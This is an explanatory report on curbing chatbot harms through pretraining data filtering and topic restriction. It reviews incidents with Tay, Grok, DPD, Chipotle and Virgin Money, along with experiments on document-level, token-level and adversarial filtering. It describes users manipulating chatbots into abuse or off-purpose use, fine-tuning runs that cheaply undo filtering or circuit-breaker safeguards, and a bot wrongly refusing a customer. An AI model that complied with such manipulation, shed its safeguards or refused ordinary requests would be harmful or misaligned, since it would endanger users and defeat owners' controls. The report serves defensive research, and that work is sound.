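# Limiting chatbot harms by selecting training data and restricting topics

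## What can go wrong with a chatbot, and who can change what it learns or discusses?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. To keep a chatbot from doing harm, people can choose the text its model learns from or limit the subjects the finished chatbot will discuss. Microsoft had done some selection of training text but apparently little to restrict topics when it released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter in March 2016.

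The Next Web reported that developers had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" the public data used to build Microsoft's chatbot Tay. But Tay kept learning from its users, and its "repeat after me" function let any of them dictate a post. According to Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, organised trolls flooded Tay with racist slogans, which it posted back. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* noted that only some of the abuse came from users asking Tay to repeat them, and that Microsoft had evidently not filtered the words Tay could use. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry".

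Microsoft had cleaned only the text that Tay started with, not what it learned afterwards. Pandorabots, another chatbot company, told Quartz that a human supervisor must approve anything its bots retain beyond a single conversation. Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, stopped discussing a whole subject when a user mentioned a single word.

### Four kinds of harm

In *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, Stanley and Lettie (2024) searched a public database of AI incidents and selected the 52 in which a chatbot's output had caused harm or could have caused it. They sorted the risks into ten categories, but four broader ones are enough for judging training data selection and topic restriction: dangerous knowledge, offensive talk, unsound advice on sensitive matters, and answers outside the chatbot's purpose.

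Dangerous knowledge is information that helps someone do serious damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. The developers were responding to a possible risk rather than a recorded attack. Because this risk comes from what the model knows, it makes sense to ask whether a developer could leave that knowledge out.

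A list of forbidden subjects would not cover offensive talk well, because a chatbot can insult people on any subject. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, attributes this partly to a new standing instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and partly to Grok's training and the posts it draws on. xAI blamed a code update that it said had restored outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

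Chatbots can give unsound advice, as New York City's MyCity chatbot did after the city launched it in October 2023. Stanley and Lettie report that it contradicted the city's own policies on basic topics, so a user who followed its advice might break the law or fail to claim a right. The city added a disclaimer. Removing legal texts from the model's training data would presumably have made the advice worse. A chatbot's owner can instead block legal questions, but then users who ask them get no answer.

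A chatbot's answers outside its purpose are often harmless in themselves. In January 2024, a customer of the parcel company DPD who couldn't find out where a parcel was got the company's chatbot to tell a joke, write a poem about the failings of automated customer service, and swear, according to BusinessLIVE (2024). It also called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part. More recently, programmers found that the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering bot would write Python code. One of them connected it to a free coding tool, which worked until the company changed its system, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* Other businesses want the same kind of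 model to write poetry and Python, so limiting the topics a chatbot discusses fits this problem much better than removing those skills from the training data.

One product can do several of these things at once. Amazon withdrew AI toys for young children after they produced disturbing content and dangerous advice in tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (2026).

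### How a chatbot is made and run

A chatbot usually involves two organisations. The developer trains the model and controls its training data. The owner runs the chatbot for users. For example, a shop may run its customer-service bot on a large AI company's model. Sometimes one company is both developer and owner, as xAI is with Grok.

The model Olmo 3 is a good worked example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data and the timings. The figures below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) unless another source is named.

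Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge corpus, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, whenever the prediction is off. Olmo 3's corpus ran to about 5.9 trillion tokens. At this stage, developers can use data filtering, which means removing chosen kinds of text before the model trains on them. No staff could read a corpus that large, and Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) note in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* that even developers generally don't know everything their datasets contain, so software has to do the sorting. The crudest tool is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that cause the software to remove a text, refuse it or pass it on for closer examination. Another is a classifier, a usually small model that sorts text into categories such as allowed and not allowed.

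To change a choice made at this stage, a developer has to pay for the training again. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips and cost about $2.75 million. The base model, meaning the model before fine-tuning, took 47 of those days. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

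Midtraining, which some papers call annealing, is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses higher-quality or specialised text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-training* (2025) describes it as a bridge to the later stages. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code, and question answering, and took about a day and a half. A developer can therefore revise the midtraining text without repeating the months of work before it.

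The result is a base model, which continues text but does not dependably behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers or polite refusals. For Olmo 3, this and related training took about nine days, much of it spent on repeated runs to find the best settings. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that pretraining a small model of 4 billion parameters costs about $26,000 in rented computing, while fine-tuning it on 500,000 examples costs about $100. These estimates exclude the labour of collecting the examples, which is often the main expense.

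Once the model is in use, its owner can change its behaviour without further training by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. An edit takes minutes, and the 16-hour Grok incident suggests that a bad one takes effect just as fast.

The owner can also add guardrails, which are separate checks on a user's message before the model receives it or on the answer before the user sees it. Guardrails need software that runs with every exchange, and often a classifier trained on labelled examples. Ji and colleagues point out that labelling harmful text often damages the mental health of the workers who do it. For a few high-stakes questions, the owner can bypass the model and return an answer that staff have approved in advance. Stanley and Lettie recommend using a mix of these approved answers and freely generated ones.

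### Who controls which stage

An owner who uses the model through a paid service sends messages to the developer's computers and gets answers back, but never has a copy of the model. The developer can monitor what happens on those computers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists duties that a law could impose on developers because they can do this. For example, a developer might have to check whether customers are fine-tuning its model on weapons-related data and cut off those who are.

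An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can run it and train it further. Whoever has a copy gains nearly all the developer's powers over its behaviour, and the developer no longer controls that copy. Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where nobody is monitoring.

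| | Developer | Owner using a paid service | Owner running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining text | Chooses all of it; revising the pretraining text means another long and costly run | No control | No control over the original text; can train the model further |
| Fine-tuning examples | Chooses them; days of computing for a mid-sized model | Only if the service offers fine-tuning, and on the developer's terms | Chooses them; from about $100 of computing for a small model |
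| System prompt | Can set general instructions | Writes its own, in minutes | Writes its own, in minutes |
| Guardrails | Can run them on its own service | Can add more to the developer's | Has to supply and run its own |
| Stopping misuse | Can close a customer's account, but cannot recall published parameters | Can switch off its own chatbot | Can switch off its own chatbot, but not other people's copies |

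Knowledge about a chatbot, like power over it, is unevenly spread. The owner knows what the chatbot is for, the developer knows roughly what went into it, and users know best how they will rely on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor in the chain has a complete picture of the system.

Who should act depends on the harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that limits on prohibited content work more reliably inside the model than as overlapping safeguards that each downstream business must build. This is persuasive for weapons knowledge, which hardly any chatbot owner needs, but it cannot hold for answers outside a chatbot's purpose, because the developer of a general model cannot know that one customer's bot should discuss only parcels.

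### What counts as data selection or topic restriction

Data selection here means removing, rewriting or adding training text at any stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Data filtering refers only to removing text. For example, a developer might delete a page of abuse, rewrite it in neutral language, or keep it and add text explaining what is wrong with it.

Topic restriction is any measure that makes a chatbot decline subjects on a forbidden list, or every subject outside an allowed list. The two lists differ most on subjects nobody anticipated. A forbidden list would have stopped DPD's poem only if someone had foreseen that customers might ask a parcel service for a poem. An allowed list of deliveries, returns and complaints would have excluded the request even if nobody had foreseen it, but would also have excluded reasonable questions that its writer forgot. An owner can enforce either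 list through the system prompt, fine-tuning or guardrails.

Two related techniques are easy to confuse with selecting training data and restricting topics. One is training on human ratings, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which gives modern chatbots much of their polish. As Ji and colleagues explain, the model writes answers, people rank them, and a second model learns to predict the rankings as a score. Further training then pushes the first model towards answers that score higher. The raters judge what the model has produced, whereas in data selection people or their software judge text before the model learns from it.

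General moderation checks messages and answers for harm, such as hatred or threats, whatever the subject. Topic restriction checks what a message is about. A polite request for a cake recipe would pass a moderation filter, but a bank's chatbot might still have good reason to decline it. Both can use the same technology, with one classifier flagging insults and another flagging recipes.

### Two ways for a filter to be wrong

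In January 2025 a Virgin Money customer asked the bank's chatbot about merging two Virgin Money savings accounts. The bot replied "Please don't use words like that" and threatened to end the chat, apparently because of the word "virgin". Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, reports that the bank apologised and said more than a single-word rule was involved. The reply was a false positive, which means a filter wrongly flagged harmless text. A false negative is unwanted text that a filter wrongly lets through, such as an insult with a dollar sign in place of each "s".

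A stricter filter usually catches more abuse but also flags more harmless text, and when abuse is rare, these false positives can outnumber the correct flags. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 10 are abusive. If its filter catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 109 messages, of which about 100 will be harmless. If the chatbot turns those customers away, it is over-refusing, which means declining requests it should have answered. The same arithmetic applies to filtering a training corpus, but there a false positive removes a useful document and no customer notices.

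### What a model knows and what it tends to do

A chatbot that declines to discuss a subject may still know a great deal about it. DPD's bot, for example, had evidently learned both swear words and verse before anyone asked for them. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a strong version of this idea. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly determines which parts of it the model expresses and in what style. The amounts of training text make this plausible. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the later training of the Olmo 3 models used 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what pretraining used. The hypothesis is still only a rule of thumb. Bengio and colleagues observe that gains in ability have come increasingly from training after pretraining, so later training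 changes more than style.

A parcel company only needs its chatbot not to write rude poems, even if it could. For dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model, it matters much more whether the model lacks the knowledge or only declines to share it. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the owner's system prompt and guardrails, and can try to remove its refusals with a small fine-tuning run. Filtering the pretraining text aims to keep the model from learning the knowledge, but Ji and colleagues warned in 2023 that the amount of text makes it extremely difficult to predict how changing the data will change the model.

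## Does a chatbot stay ignorant of what is left out of its training data?

In published experiments, a language model trained without texts on a subject has much less knowledge of it, and ordinary further training doesn't restore that knowledge. But someone with the right texts can still train the model on the subject, and anyone can give it a document that contains the answer. Most of the evidence concerns scientific knowledge. Filtering training data works less well at preventing behaviour such as insults, which takes no special knowledge.

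### Removing whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of them work at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They wanted a model that knew little about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, but was otherwise normal. As a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, they used a public collection of 24,453 scientific papers that experts had identified as dual-use, on subjects such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses.

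Their filter works in two steps. The first is a blocklist. A language model read 15,231 of the papers and extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then checked that each one, on its own, related to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology. The final list has 6,178 terms, including obvious ones such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, and less obvious ones such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". A document with fewer than two listed terms stays in the training data without further review.

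A document with two or more terms goes to the second step, a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 examples. Nearly all of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite some as lectures, news articles and exams to help the classifier recognise the subject in other forms. The classifier scores a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. They set this very low threshold because they preferred to lose harmless documents rather than let dual-use ones through.

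If a developer puts a million midtraining documents through this filter, about 906,400 contain fewer than two blocklisted terms and pass immediately. Using the blocklist alone, the developer would remove the other 93,600, or 9.36% of the total. If the classifier then checks those 93,600, it removes 49,600 (4.96% of the total) and keeps 44,000, nearly half of what the blocklist alone would have removed. The classifier has to process fewer than one in ten of the original documents.

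The two steps together still removed many documents by mistake, including a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the Covid pandemic cut short, a news report on oil prices, and a programmers' discussion of how to protect software from copying. On a labelled test set, the blocklist alone caught 98% of the dual-use documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dual-use. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure error rates on the real training data because that would have required too much labelling, but they accept that the false positive rate is probably high.

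To test how the filter affects a model, the researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, including 50 billion for midtraining. One model trained on unfiltered text. For a second, the researchers filtered the pretraining and midtraining text with the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A third used the same pretraining text as the second, but its midtraining text went through both filtering steps. The filtered models repeated a little of their remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

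The biology test was a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model rates how probable each answer is without seeing the other options, and the most probable answer counts as its choice.

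| Training text | Dual-use biology, multiple choice | Dual-use biology, answers rated separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone at both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist for pretraining, both steps for midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | Varies by test |

When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered ones scored at about the level of guessing. On multiple choice they stayed 9 or 10 points above it, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for spotting a right answer. The higher general score in the third row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is probably not a real benefit of filtering. The two filtered models did about equally well, although the classifier had kept nearly half of the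 midtraining documents that the blocklist would have removed, so much of the text that a blocklist removes on its own is evidently harmless.

However, even the unfiltered model had not learned much biology. The researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the original version of the biology test. It scored 43% on the multiple-choice questions, while published models of similar size scored between 52% and 65%. The experiment is good evidence that filtering prevents a small model from learning a little, but it is harder to say whether filtering would prevent a large model from learning much more.

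Filtering took little computation compared with training. Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Preparing the filter and running both steps on all the text took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as many. About half of those operations went to generating examples for the classifier, and a developer could reuse those examples. The percentage should be lower for larger models, because the classifier's work depends only on the amount of text, whereas the computation for training also grows with the size of the model.

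Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got a weaker result from a similar experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways to find it, from searching for the names of dangerous things to asking one of Anthropic's large models to judge each document. The large model did best on artificial test documents but cost too much to run on a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. When they added the large model's judgement as a second check, scores on the weapons questions rose slightly after filtering instead of falling. Chen and colleagues suspect that their artificial documents were too unlike real ones. If so, a developer cannot rely on a classifier's test score to predict how well it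 will filter.

They report that filtering cut the model's performance on weapons questions by 33% relative to guessing, which scores 25%. Raw accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the model's margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Its scores on tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The result is closer to that of O'Brien and colleagues than it first looks, because by the same calculation they cut their model's margin on multiple-choice questions by 42% or 50%, depending on the filter.

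### Teaching the subject back

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the text that its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues did this to their own models, fine-tuning them on the dual-use papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens in total. A step is one adjustment of the model's parameters after a batch of text.

The filtered models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards did. The main alternative was circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text and leaves the rest alone. It had done about as well as filtering on the ordinary biology questions. But several hundred training steps are usually enough to undo safeguards like this, which developers add after pretraining. Circuit breaking failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text, whereas the filtered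 models' biology scores did not change. A business that adapts an open-weight model for its own use could therefore remove a safeguard added after pretraining without intending to.

O'Brien and colleagues also mixed false biology into the midtraining text, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This did not help, and the models scored higher on dual-use biology by several measures, possibly because text that merely sounded like biology made them better at guessing.

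The 10,000-step attack on the filter in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone could reverse that filter for less than $100 of computing. Their own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from sentences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected their performance on other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

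The estimate of $100 assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues think that getting it is the main obstacle. The collection of papers they used, together with its test questions and companion sets on other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make. Text on how to build an actual weapon would presumably be harder to collect than published papers on virology, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need or how good it would have to be. Within those limits, the argument seems right, because a person who has already gathered the right texts, and understands them well enough to choose among them, has less need of a chatbot's help. Filtering protects best against people who have neither the texts nor the expertise, who are also the people a knowledgeable chatbot would help most.

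### Removing single words

A filter that judges whole documents has to keep or discard all of an article about growing vegetables that mentions salmonella once. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They did so partly because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, had unexpectedly learned some basic French from the scraps of French quoted in them. If a model can learn from a few words in an otherwise harmless document, a document filter must either let those words through or discard a lot of good text to remove them.

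Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

The researchers labelled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They applied one to a model from Google, had another model describe the features, and picked 600 whose descriptions were medical. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than usual. The label then spread from token to neighbouring token as long as each drew at least some response from a medical feature, so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" can get the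 label, not just its last word.

Running this tool on a whole corpus would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used it to label 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, and trained a small classifier on those. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" can be a medical or a computing term depending on context.

They then had two ways to keep a model from learning a medical token. Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far off the model's predictions are. Suppose the classifier has marked "catheter" in the sentence "The nurse removed the catheter before lunch". One option is to ignore that token in the loss. The model still receives the word as input when it predicts "before lunch", but its prediction of "catheter" itself doesn't count. The other option is to also hide the word by replacing it with a meaningless placeholder. Ignoring the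 token leaves the sentence intact, but the model may learn something about catheters from the surrounding words. Hiding the word prevents this but leaves a gap in the text.

Either way, the model still learns from the words about the nurse and the lunch. A document filter would have removed those words along with the catheter, or kept all of them. Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering in models of 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Whenever the two methods weakened a model's grasp of medical text equally, the token-filtered model was better at biology.

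Rathi and Radford's most striking figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model with hidden tokens. They measured how badly this model predicted medical text, then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. The answer was about one seven-thousandth of what the filtered model had used, so nearly all the computing used in training had added nothing to its medical knowledge. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. The 7,000-fold figure is probably rough, because the smallest model they trained used very roughly a thousandth of the computing of the largest. One seven-thousandth appears to be less than they used for any model, so the figure seems to depend on extending a trend line.

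The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. Other tests also suggested that the filtering worked. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, and no worse than it on other subjects.

When Rathi and Radford asked common health questions, the models with token filtering still answered, but often with nonsense or confident errors. One wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Such a chatbot would be useless to a would-be poisoner, but it could also harm a patient who believed it, so the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model with hidden tokens refused about twice as many new medical questions as the unfiltered model, despite knowing less about medicine, and showed no notable rise in refusals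 elsewhere. Rathi and Radford think it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model with document filtering was poor at telling medical questions from harmless ones and refused both almost equally often.

### Training against the removed subject

A filter discards the text it catches, but Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of that text in training. Working at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, they again took medicine as the stand-in and removed the most medical 20% of the corpus. They then used the most medical quarter of the removed text as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, called gradient ascent, which adjusted the model to make that text less probable.

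They then fine-tuned each finished model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it took before the model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. These are the figures for models of about 1 billion parameters:

| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
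| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with training against the subject | 2.09 million |

The added training made the filter about 20 times harder to undo, compared with only 3 times for the smallest models, which have 113 million parameters. But all these amounts of text are small. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so 0.10 million tokens of medical papers is about the length of one novel, and 2.09 million is perhaps twenty novels. Glarou and Jaggi note that the larger figure is 0.010% of the text the model originally trained on.

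The table also helps interpret the 7,000-fold slowdown. Token filtering leaves a model far more ignorant than document filtering does, but in this experiment undoing it took only about twice as much text as undoing document filtering. A model that knows little can still learn quickly, and only slow learning protects an open-weight model from someone who wants to retrain it.

A filter was undone by 0.10 million tokens here, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 305 million, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi mainly measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which must depend partly on vocabulary and style, and a model can pick those up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on medical questions. Long after their suppressed model had caught up on predicting papers, it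 still did worse on the questions than the model with document filtering alone, though by then no worse than the one with token filtering.

Training a model against a subject somewhat weakens its knowledge of related subjects. The models lost a little general ability and rather more knowledge of biology. False positives also do more harm, because developers may train the model against a harmless document instead of merely leaving it out.

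### What developers disclose

Many developers of current models filter their pretraining text for dangerous content, but they publish little about how. Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as widely used, citing reports on models from Meta and Google among others. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes a document in which OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at several such statements and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, how the filter worked, or how anyone had checked its effectiveness.

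Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive". She thinks they keep quiet about their pretraining partly for competitive reasons and partly for fear of copyright claims. As a result, a business that builds a chatbot on one of these models can't find out from the developer's statements how much knowledge of a dangerous subject the model contains, and would have to run its own tests.

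Anthropic has experimented with filtering training data, but calls it "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed abilities, so a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker get a chatbot that lacks the same knowledge. Anthropic has also worked on confining dual-use knowledge to a small part of a model's parameters during training. A developer could then remove that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users.

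### Search tools, supplied documents and other gaps

A chatbot can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if that information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with its answer in the summary of a dual-use paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary along with the question. Many chatbots can now search the web, so they may be able to find the missing document themselves. The more a chatbot relies on what it finds instead of what it learned in training, the less filtering can prevent.

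O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone whose chatbot can find the information could have found it without the chatbot. This is fair when the answer is in a single summary. It is less convincing when the chatbot has to find thirty papers, work out which of them matter and explain them to a beginner. A test with one short document per question cannot measure how well a chatbot does this. Background knowledge presumably helps with such work, though, and a filtered model has less of it. None of these experiments shows which effect is larger.

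Filtering may remove useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly damaged knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed some research on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease, and an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics. Overall scores hardly changed, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect. For instance, a multiple-choice exam would not show that a model had become less helpful to someone who studies liver disease.

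Developers also have to decide what to remove, and dual-use knowledge has no clear boundary between harmful and useful. A model trained without text about weapons may still know most of the underlying science, but if developers remove the science too, they lose a tool for medicine. Token filtering lets them remove text more precisely, but they still have to choose what to remove. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for tokens about medicine, while they want to remove whatever makes a model better at medicine, which may include text that never mentions the subject.

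The labels are imperfect even for the boundary the researchers chose. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they deliberately added errors to its output, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove even slightly suspicious text. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough to learn the permitted subjects from what remains, though it also loses some general ability.

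Nobody has published a test of this kind on a model close in size to the leading ones. Among the models in these experiments whose size is public, those in *Deep Ignorance* are the largest. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, of which only about 23 billion are active at a time, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens of text. That is more than 70 times the parameters and over 40 times the text of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Biderman told Fortune that most academic and non-profit groups can't afford even the smaller experiments. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*.

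Filtering may become more or less effective as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's language models and Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, filtering removed more capability from larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse, because a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or work it out from material that a search tool supplies. Evidence from companies is also mixed. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien was pleased that Anthropic's results resembled those of *Deep Ignorance*, but found both hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results. O'Brien wants public research on how the effects of filtering change as models grow, which seems to be the only way to resolve the disagreement.

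### One layer among several

None of these researchers proposes to rely on filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Filtering resists fine-tuning but fails when someone supplies a document. Circuit breaking doesn't withstand fine-tuning, but it did keep models from using the dual-use papers the researchers gave them. Models with both safeguards did best overall and were also more resistant to prompts containing a series of worked examples. However, no combination of safeguards stopped a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the subject and then also given the document.

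Rathi and Radford likewise write that filtering should not be the only safeguard, and their refusal experiment suggests that filtering can make another safeguard work better. They also see a possible benefit in the long reasoning that a filtered model would need to write out for a subject it had never learned, since this would give a monitoring system more text to check.

On a paid service, a developer could combine these layers with different levels of access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a database of dual-use research, but only for users the developer has vetted. The model's ability to use information it looks up, which is a weakness in an open-weight model, would be useful here because the same model could serve a vaccine laboratory and the general public. Rathi and Radford instead propose two versions, a filtered one for everyone and a complete one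 for trusted users. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered one on the removed text, which is fairly cheap for a company that has kept that text.

If a developer's monitoring is good enough to stop people from looking up dangerous material through its chatbot, it should also be able to stop the chatbot from reciting that material from memory. The best reason for such a developer to filter the training data as well is that monitoring sometimes fails and thieves might steal the model, and in either case it helps if the model knows less. The case for filtering is much stronger for an open-weight model, because the only safeguards that come with the download are those in the parameters. Of the ones that researchers have tested, filtering is among the hardest to remove.

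## Does removing offensive text make a chatbot less offensive?

Removing offensive text from the training data reduces a model's offensive output but does not eliminate it. In a 2023 comparison, the strictest filter roughly halved offensive output. Filtering also made the models worse at recognising abuse, and in a later experiment, models trained on more abuse were easier to correct afterwards. Developers correct nearly every chatbot in some way before release, so they have to judge a filter by how the corrected model behaves.

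### How a toxicity filter scores text

Researchers call rude, hateful or threatening text toxic. They have usually detected it with Perspective, a classifier run by Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective was trained on online comments that people had marked as profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group, and it gives any text a score from 0 to 1. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) explains that Perspective's makers calibrated the score as a probability, so about 80% of comments that score 0.8 should be ones that readers would call toxic.

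The developer then has to choose a cut-off score. Perspective's documentation suggests anything from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. If a war novel full of swearing scores 0.6, a cut-off of 0.5 would remove it, but raising the cut-off to 0.7 would keep both the novel and any real abuse with the same score. Blocklists are cruder. The original version of C4, a widely used corpus of English web pages, left out every page that contained even one word from a public list of obscenities.

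Perspective's scores are only a rough guide. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, three of the researchers rated 100 web documents, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with Perspective's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On 100 passages written by OpenAI's GPT-2, the correlation was only 0.65. So Perspective is less reliable on machine-written text, which is what researchers need it to grade when they test a model. It also tends to overstate the toxicity of harmless text that mentions minorities. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026, after which nobody can repeat the older measurements with the same tool.

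Newer filters use language models to rate text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used GPT-4 and a much smaller model to sort web text into five levels of safety risk. It also used a classifier that takes less computing power, trained on 10,000 examples that experts had labelled. It aimed to remove harmful text without losing facts. Such a filter might keep a history of a massacre and drop a page that celebrates one, though both contain the same violent words.

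### What a cleaner diet achieves

Gehman and colleagues tested how easily a model produces toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, drawing equally from four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. They used the first half as a prompt, which the model continued 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. They then counted the prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more for toxicity.

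GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the harmless prompts and 88% of the toxic ones. Further training on non-toxic web documents lowered those rates to 23% and 59%. Further training on toxic documents raised them to 77% and 96%. Preventing GPT-2 from using any word on a list of slurs and profanities helped less than the non-toxic training did, lowering the rate for harmless prompts only from 48% to 43%.

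Some of the prompts that most reliably led to toxic text contained nothing offensive. An opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of" could be enough. But the test is demanding, because each prompt gets 25 attempts and one toxic continuation counts against it. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a 23% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts would mean that about one continuation in a hundred was toxic. At that rate, a product with millions of users would produce toxic text every day, even though a single user might never see any.

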